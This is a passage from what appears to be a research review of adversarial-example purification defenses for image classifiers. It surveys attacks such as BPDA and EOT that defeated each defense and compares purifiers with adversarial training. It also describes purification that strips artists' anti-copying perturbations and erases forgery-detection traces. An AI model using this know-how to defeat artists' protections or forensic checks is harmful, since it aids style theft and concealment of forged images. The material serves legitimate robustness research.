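| Gaussian noise, 16/255 | 3.4 | 39.6 | 12.1 |
| Diffusion, fixed noise level 0.2 | 4.0 | 85.0 | 50.8 |
| DC-4 | 3.0 | 87.5 | 57.5 |
| DC-4, more noise | 5.3 | 89.2 | 80.8 |

The diffusion purifiers lost up to 34 points but still performed much better than the simple transformations. On a subset of 20 pages, the adaptive attack left SSNI with 30% and DiffCAP with 10%. Lin and colleagues describe the diffusion purifiers' results as upper bounds, and their further checks suggest that the bounds are loose.

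Running the attack for 180 steps and adding a restart lowered accuracy on 20 pages from 95.0% to 80.0% for the fixed noise level, and from 97.5% to 95.0% for DC-4. The 60-step attack had therefore not converged against the fixed level. These starting accuracies are far above those in the table, which take the worst of several perturbations per page. The check probably covered only the perturbation that changes each pixel separately, so it provides little evidence about whether the smooth, low-frequency attack had converged.

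Lin and colleagues also varied the budget on ten pages, so each page counts for ten percentage points. DC-4's accuracy was 70% at 8/255, 75% at 24/255 and 30% at 128/255. With the fixed noise level, it was 80%, 75% and 35%. Accuracy falls at the largest budget, as one of the usual checks for masked gradients requires. But a change of 128/255 is enough to blend the wrong product's photo in equal parts with a picture of the requested product, so an attack that still fails on about a third of the pages is probably missing perturbations that would work.

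Neither check was run on the most robust purifier in the table, DC-4 with more noise. Its 80.8% was measured only against the 60-step attack, and the text task was not tested with any adaptive attack.

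## Why cleaning the input does not by itself stop an adaptive attacker

Input-cleaning defenses obstruct attackers in many different ways, but a few techniques have overcome most of these obstacles. In the table, "earlier" is accuracy under a weaker attack, often the defense designers' own, and "left" is accuracy under a stronger one. Datasets and budgets differ between rows, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

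| Defense | Obstacle | What removed it | Attack by | Earlier (%) | Left (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, ImageNet | Rounding without a useful derivative | Differentiable version of JPEG | Shin and Song | 30.4 | 0.6 |
| Realistic neural codec, ImageNet | Rough loss surface | 400 attack steps instead of ten | Räber and colleagues | 36.1 | 19.2 |
| Thermometer encoding, CIFAR-10 | Jumps in the code | BPDA with ramps | Athalye and colleagues | 50 | 0 |
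| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | Unpredictable pattern | EOT | Athalye and colleagues | 32.8 | 0 |
| Strongest transformation of Guo and colleagues, ImageNet | Randomness and missing derivatives | EOT with BPDA | Athalye and colleagues | over 60 | 0 |
| BaRT, Imagenette | Ten random transformations in a row | Exact gradients where they exist | Sitawarin and colleagues | 52.3 | 25.2 |
| MagNet, CIFAR-10 | Secret choice of autoencoder | Attacking 32 other autoencoders at once | Carlini and Wagner | 81 | 0 |
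| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | Vanishing gradients in a long search | BPDA with the identity | Athalye and colleagues | 46 | 9 |
| Defense-GAN, MNIST | Errors in the search | Averaging over small shifts | Jalal and colleagues | 55 | 3 |
| Guided denoiser, ImageNet | None, as earlier attacks ignored it | Ordinary PGD | Athalye and Carlini | 75.2 | 0 |
| ADP, CIFAR-10 | Ten denoising steps after random noise | Direct gradients with EOT | Croce and colleagues | 69.7 | 33.7 |
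| Smooth energy-based purifier, CIFAR-10 | 1,500 steps, too many to store | Checkpointing | Du and colleagues | 49.8 | 6.1 |
| GDMP, CIFAR-10 | Guidance at every denoising step | Gradients through the guidance too | Kassis and colleagues | 79.6 | 19.5 |
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | 100 random denoising steps | Checkpointing with EOT | Du and colleagues | 70.6 | 45.7 |
| DDPM purifier, CIFAR-10 | Many random denoising steps | Checkpointing with EOT | Du and colleagues | 64.7 | 40.2 |

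The DDPM purifier follows DiffPure's method, using the discrete diffusion process of Ho and colleagues. Its accuracy fell further, to 35.3%, when Du and colleagues averaged 50 purifications.

Most of the techniques are better ways of computing or averaging a gradient. They did not change the defense, so the adversarial examples they found already existed, and the defense's long search or random draw had only made them hard to find.

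### The preprocessor and classifier as one classifier

An attacker has no reason to care where the preprocessor ends and the classifier begins. Together they form a single classifier $F(x) = f(g(x))$, which is robust at an image $x$ with correct label $y$ exactly when

$$f(g(x+\delta)) = y \quad \text{for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\| \le \epsilon$$

The attacker can choose any image in a small ball around $x$. The preprocessor $g$ maps this ball to a new set of images, and the classifier $f$ must label every image in that set correctly. It doesn't matter whether the cleaned images look natural, resemble the original or have lost their perturbation. If $g$ is random, each image in the ball has some probability of being mislabeled, and the attacker looks for the image with the highest probability.

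If a designer found a $g$ that met this condition for an ordinary classifier and nearly all natural images, $F$ would be a robust classifier. Conversely, given a robust classifier $h$, a designer could build a $g$ that replaces every picture $h$ labels "cat" with the same stock photograph of a cat, and likewise for the other classes. An ordinary $f$ classifies the stock photographs correctly, so with this $g$ in front of it, $f$ would be as robust as $h$. Perfect cleaning is therefore about as hard as robust classification.

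### A drawing with two classes

A small drawing shows how cleaning can fail. Let every natural picture be a point on a horizontal line, with cats to the left of 0 and dogs to the right. Moving up or down adds a pattern that no natural picture contains. The classifier learned only from points on the line, and its border happens to be tilted. With $u$ for the horizontal position and $v$ for the vertical one, it answers "dog" when

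$$u + 5v > 0$$

Suppose a cat is at $u=-2$, $v=0$, and an attacker may move it by up to 1. Increasing $v$ by 0.45 gives $-2 + 2.25 = 0.25$, so the classifier labels the cat "dog".

Now suppose a preprocessor rounds $v$ to the nearest whole number to erase detail. The height of 0.45 becomes 0, and the attack fails. An attacker who knows about the rounding moves the cat up by 0.6 instead. The new height rounds to 1, and the classifier gets $-2+5=3$, which is further on the dog side than before.

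Rounding more coarsely would help in the drawing, where all natural pictures have the same height, but it cannot work for all possible pictures. At a budget of 8/255, 32 allowed changes in a row can turn any picture into any other, so a preprocessor that erased every allowed change to every picture would return the same output for all of them. A useful preprocessor therefore needs borders where its output changes, and it is safe only if no natural picture is within the budget of a harmful border. MNIST's nearly black and white pixels leave room to keep borders that far away, but the colours of CIFAR-10 do not.

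A projector sets $v$ to 0, which removes any vertical change, however large, but the classifier can still make mistakes on the line. Suppose its training data had few cats around $u=-1.5$ and it labels images there "dog". If the attacker moves the cat from $-2$ to $-1.5$, the projector leaves it unchanged because it is already on the line. This is an on-manifold adversarial example, the kind that would defeat even an ideal Defense-GAN. The attacker can move in only two directions along a line but has more to choose from in real image sets. Liu and Wei quote estimates of about 30 dimensions for CIFAR-100, a relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and 45 for ImageNet.

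Diffusion purifiers act more like an incomplete projector. Liu and Wei work this out for pictures that follow a Gaussian distribution. One step of size $h$ along the score multiplies a change by

$$1 - \frac{h}{\sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of natural pictures in the direction of the change. Suppose $h$ is 0.01, and the variance is 0.02 vertically and 4 horizontally. Ten steps then shrink a vertical change to about a thousandth of its size, while a horizontal change keeps almost 98%. An attacker who ignores the purifier mostly makes vertical changes, and one who takes it into account can look for horizontal ones.

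Adding more noise makes the purifier shrink changes to the input more. In tests on CIFAR-10 with the noise fixed and known to the attacker, a DDPM purifier with 10 steps shrank random changes to 55% of their length, and accuracy under attack was 0.1%. With 150 steps, it shrank them to 20%, and accuracy rose to 35.3%. But more noise also destroys more of the information the classifier needs, so a defender can't keep increasing it.

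The defender also can't rely on random noise to restore the correct classification of an attacked image. Liu and Wei took 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and gradually turned a random perturbation into an adversarial one of the same length. The classifier's accuracy dropped abruptly, typically from 75% to 25% within about a ninth of the transition. They conclude that adversarial images fill broad, continuous regions rather than scattered pockets. Misclassification depends mainly on how far the image has moved in the adversarial direction, and a little random noise hardly changes that distance.

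### Exceptions and partial successes

Cleaning alone therefore gives no guarantee, although a particular $g$ and $f$ may still meet the condition for many images. Where defenders have come close to meeting it, something besides cleaning contributed.

On MNIST, much of the robustness came from the data itself. In randomized smoothing, the guarantee comes from adding noise and taking a majority vote over the classifier's predictions on the noisy copies, and a good denoiser only raises the certified radius.

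Training a purifier on attacks gives it information about the classifier's mistakes. This is adversarial training applied to the purifier, and it raised DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by five to seven points. How much the purifier can learn depends on which attacks it trains on. *FlowPure* (2025) trains a purifier on adversarial examples made for the classifier alone, so the designer can prepare them all in advance, but the purifier never trains on an attack aimed at itself. ADBM instead trains on examples from attacks through the denoiser.

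The roughly 45% accuracy that DiffPure retains under attack is harder to dismiss. Part of it comes from shrinking the ball of allowed images, and much of the rest comes from random draws that the attacker cannot predict. Better attacks may reduce both parts.

Adding a purifier to a robust classifier lowered the classifier's accuracy, even though purification should help a robust classifier even more if it shrinks perturbations. The purifier's own noise is a likely reason. Liu and Wei found that this noise contributed about 170 times as much variance to the purified image as small changes to the input did. The classifier therefore gets a weaker perturbation, but on an image that the purifier has altered far more than the attacker could.

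### Who moves last

The order in which the two sides choose also matters. Let $S(g,\delta)$ be the attacker's success when the defender uses preprocessor $g$ and the attacker adds perturbation $\delta$. Then

$$\max_\delta \min_g S(g,\delta) \;\le\; \min_g \max_\delta S(g,\delta)$$

On the left, the attacker commits to a perturbation $\delta$ and the defender then chooses a preprocessor. A defender who knew $\delta$ could subtract it. On the right, the defender commits first and the attacker responds. Either side does at least as well choosing second as choosing first.

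The operator of a deployed classifier usually has to choose a defense first, because the preprocessor is already running when the attacker prepares an image. Athalye and colleagues therefore define an adaptive attack as one built after the defense has been completely specified. If the designers then change the defense, someone has to attack the new version. They also point out that a defender has to show that no attack works, while an attacker needs to find only one that does.

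Preprocessing has a much better chance against a perturbation that can no longer change, such as the protective perturbations that people add to their own pictures before publishing them. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion can learn a face or an artistic style from a small set of pictures, and tools such as Glaze alter artwork slightly to disrupt this. The artist is technically the attacker here, and has to choose the perturbation before publishing. Someone who wants to copy the style can then download the picture, run it through DiffPure or a similar purifier, and train on the result.

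Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, looked for perturbations that survive this. Ideally, the artist would choose $\delta$ to make training fail on the purified picture:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \eta}\; \min_{\theta}\; L\big(g(x+\delta);\,\theta\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights of the generator that the copier trains, $L$ for its training loss, and $\eta$ for the largest change the artist allows. Yang and colleagues judged that computing gradients through both the purifier and the generator would take too much computation. They also doubted that a perturbation could steer the purifier precisely, because purified images vary far more than the perturbation. Their method, AntiPure, instead attacks the purifier, using a perturbation chosen to make the purifier's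 output as different as possible from its input.

They found purifiers harder to disrupt than generators, for three reasons. Stable Diffusion first passes a picture through an encoder that is easy to fool, and the purifiers they studied have no encoder. The copier trains the generator on the altered pictures but does not change the purifier's weights, so the pictures cannot corrupt them. And purification adds only moderate noise, so large shapes stay in place and the attack can affect little more than fine texture.

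AntiPure therefore targets fine texture and is also designed to disrupt how the network tracks the amount of noise it is removing. After purification and training, its perturbations distorted the generator's output more than earlier protective ones did, with less visible change to the published picture. But Yang and colleagues considered it infeasible to distort large structures, and settled for making copies harder to produce and easier to recognize. The artist also has to protect a picture before knowing which purifier a copier will later use on it.

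Traces of image editing are also fixed in advance. A camera leaves regular patterns in a photograph, and forgery detectors look for places where editing has disturbed them. In *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics*, diffusion purification removed most of this evidence. On one set of forged photographs, the overlap between the edited region and the region the detector TruFor marked fell from 0.34 to 0.05, where 1 is a perfect match. An ordinary denoiser, BM3D, reduced it to 0.08, so removing a signal that cannot adapt may not require a generative model.

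### Transferred and black-box attacks

Adversarial examples made for the classifier alone are also fixed perturbations, and preprocessors handle many of them well. They did not measurably reduce DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10. Even the guided denoiser withstood most of them, although ordinary PGD run against the denoiser and classifier together defeated it completely.

Cleaning the input protects a model only if the attacker has not planned for a preprocessor. Carlini and Wagner's attack on MagNet showed that keeping the weights secret is not enough to stop an attacker who has.

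A random preprocessor hinders attackers who rely on queries, because it makes every answer noisy. This helps explain why Square Attack did little against DiffPure. The noise is useful when the operator can limit queries, but much less so against an attacker who can keep resubmitting an image.

### Comparison with adversarial training

Adversarial training aims directly to make $f$ label the whole ball correctly. The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks the results. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust models from 2018 to 2024 on its CIFAR-10 list for 8/255. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the model from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) as number one.

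The table compares leading models from that list with diffusion purifiers attacked through exact gradients. All the classifiers are WideResNets.

| System | Classifier | No attack (%) | Under attack (%) | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, Bartoldson and colleagues | 94-16 | 93.7 | 73.7 | AutoAttack |
| Adversarial training, best listed model of this size | 28-10 | 92.2 | 67.7 | AutoAttack |
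| NADD | 70-16 | 90.7 | 60.0 | PGD with EOT |
| NADD | 28-10 | 90.2 | 59.5 | PGD with EOT |
| DiffPure with adversarial denoising training | 28-10 | 89.9 | 55.8 | PGD with EOT |
| ADBM | 70-16 | 91.9 | 47.7 | PGD with EOT |
| DiffPure | 28-10 | 89.0 | 45.7 | APGD with EOT |

The best adversarially trained model leads the best of these purifiers by almost 14 points, or by about eight points with a WideResNet-28-10. The use of different attacks in the evaluations does not explain this lead. Bartoldson and colleagues note that PGD leaves adversarially trained networks with about one point more accuracy than AutoAttack does, so using PGD throughout would slightly widen the gap.

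Using AutoAttack throughout would overstate the purifiers' robustness. Nguyen and colleagues reported that NADD beat adversarial training under AutoAttack, but the best adversarially trained network in their comparison scored 66.56%, well below the current leader. *AMRM-Pure* (2026), which presents another purifier, also warns that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion models, and uses a version with full gradients. PurSAMERE's 67.9% isn't in the table because it comes from BPDA alone.

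One apparent gain in robustness on the leaderboard came from a filter that obstructed the attack. MeanSparse adds this filter to the features inside an adversarially trained network. Applied to the top model, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. When the attack used BPDA to get past the filter, accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly lower than without the filter. The same filter raised another network's accuracy from 71.07% to 72.08%, but BPDA then lowered it to 68.94%.

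Purifiers can have the advantage when the attack differs from the one the network was trained against, as ADBM did under an $\ell_1$ attack. At the leaderboard's budget, though, purifiers are less robust, and they are also far slower. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) reports 0.002 seconds per CIFAR-10 image for an adversarially trained model and 1.49 seconds for a diffusion purifier, about 745 times as long. On ImageNet, the times were 0.005 and 5.11 seconds. The top leaderboard model is unusually large, but even if it took ten times as long as the adversarially trained model in the CIFAR-10 test, it would still be about 75 times as fast as the purifier.

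Newer purifiers differ in speed. NADD needs only about a quarter of DiffPure's time on ImageNet. *TARO* (2026) combines denoising estimates from several noise levels at each step, and acknowledges that its method requires more computation and has no certificate.

Adversarial training also takes a lot of computation, but only once. Training the top model took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations and used 300 million synthetic images. Those images came from diffusion models and related generators, including EDM, the type of model that NADD uses as its purifier. For this budget, diffusion models have so far helped more by generating training images than by filtering the classifier's input.

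Scaling up further may not solve the problem either. Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolate that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that reaching human performance with current methods would take about $10^{30}$ operations. In their small study, people also scored only about 90% on the attacked pictures. In the other 10%, the attack had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fit, so even a perfect preprocessor should not be expected to recover that label.
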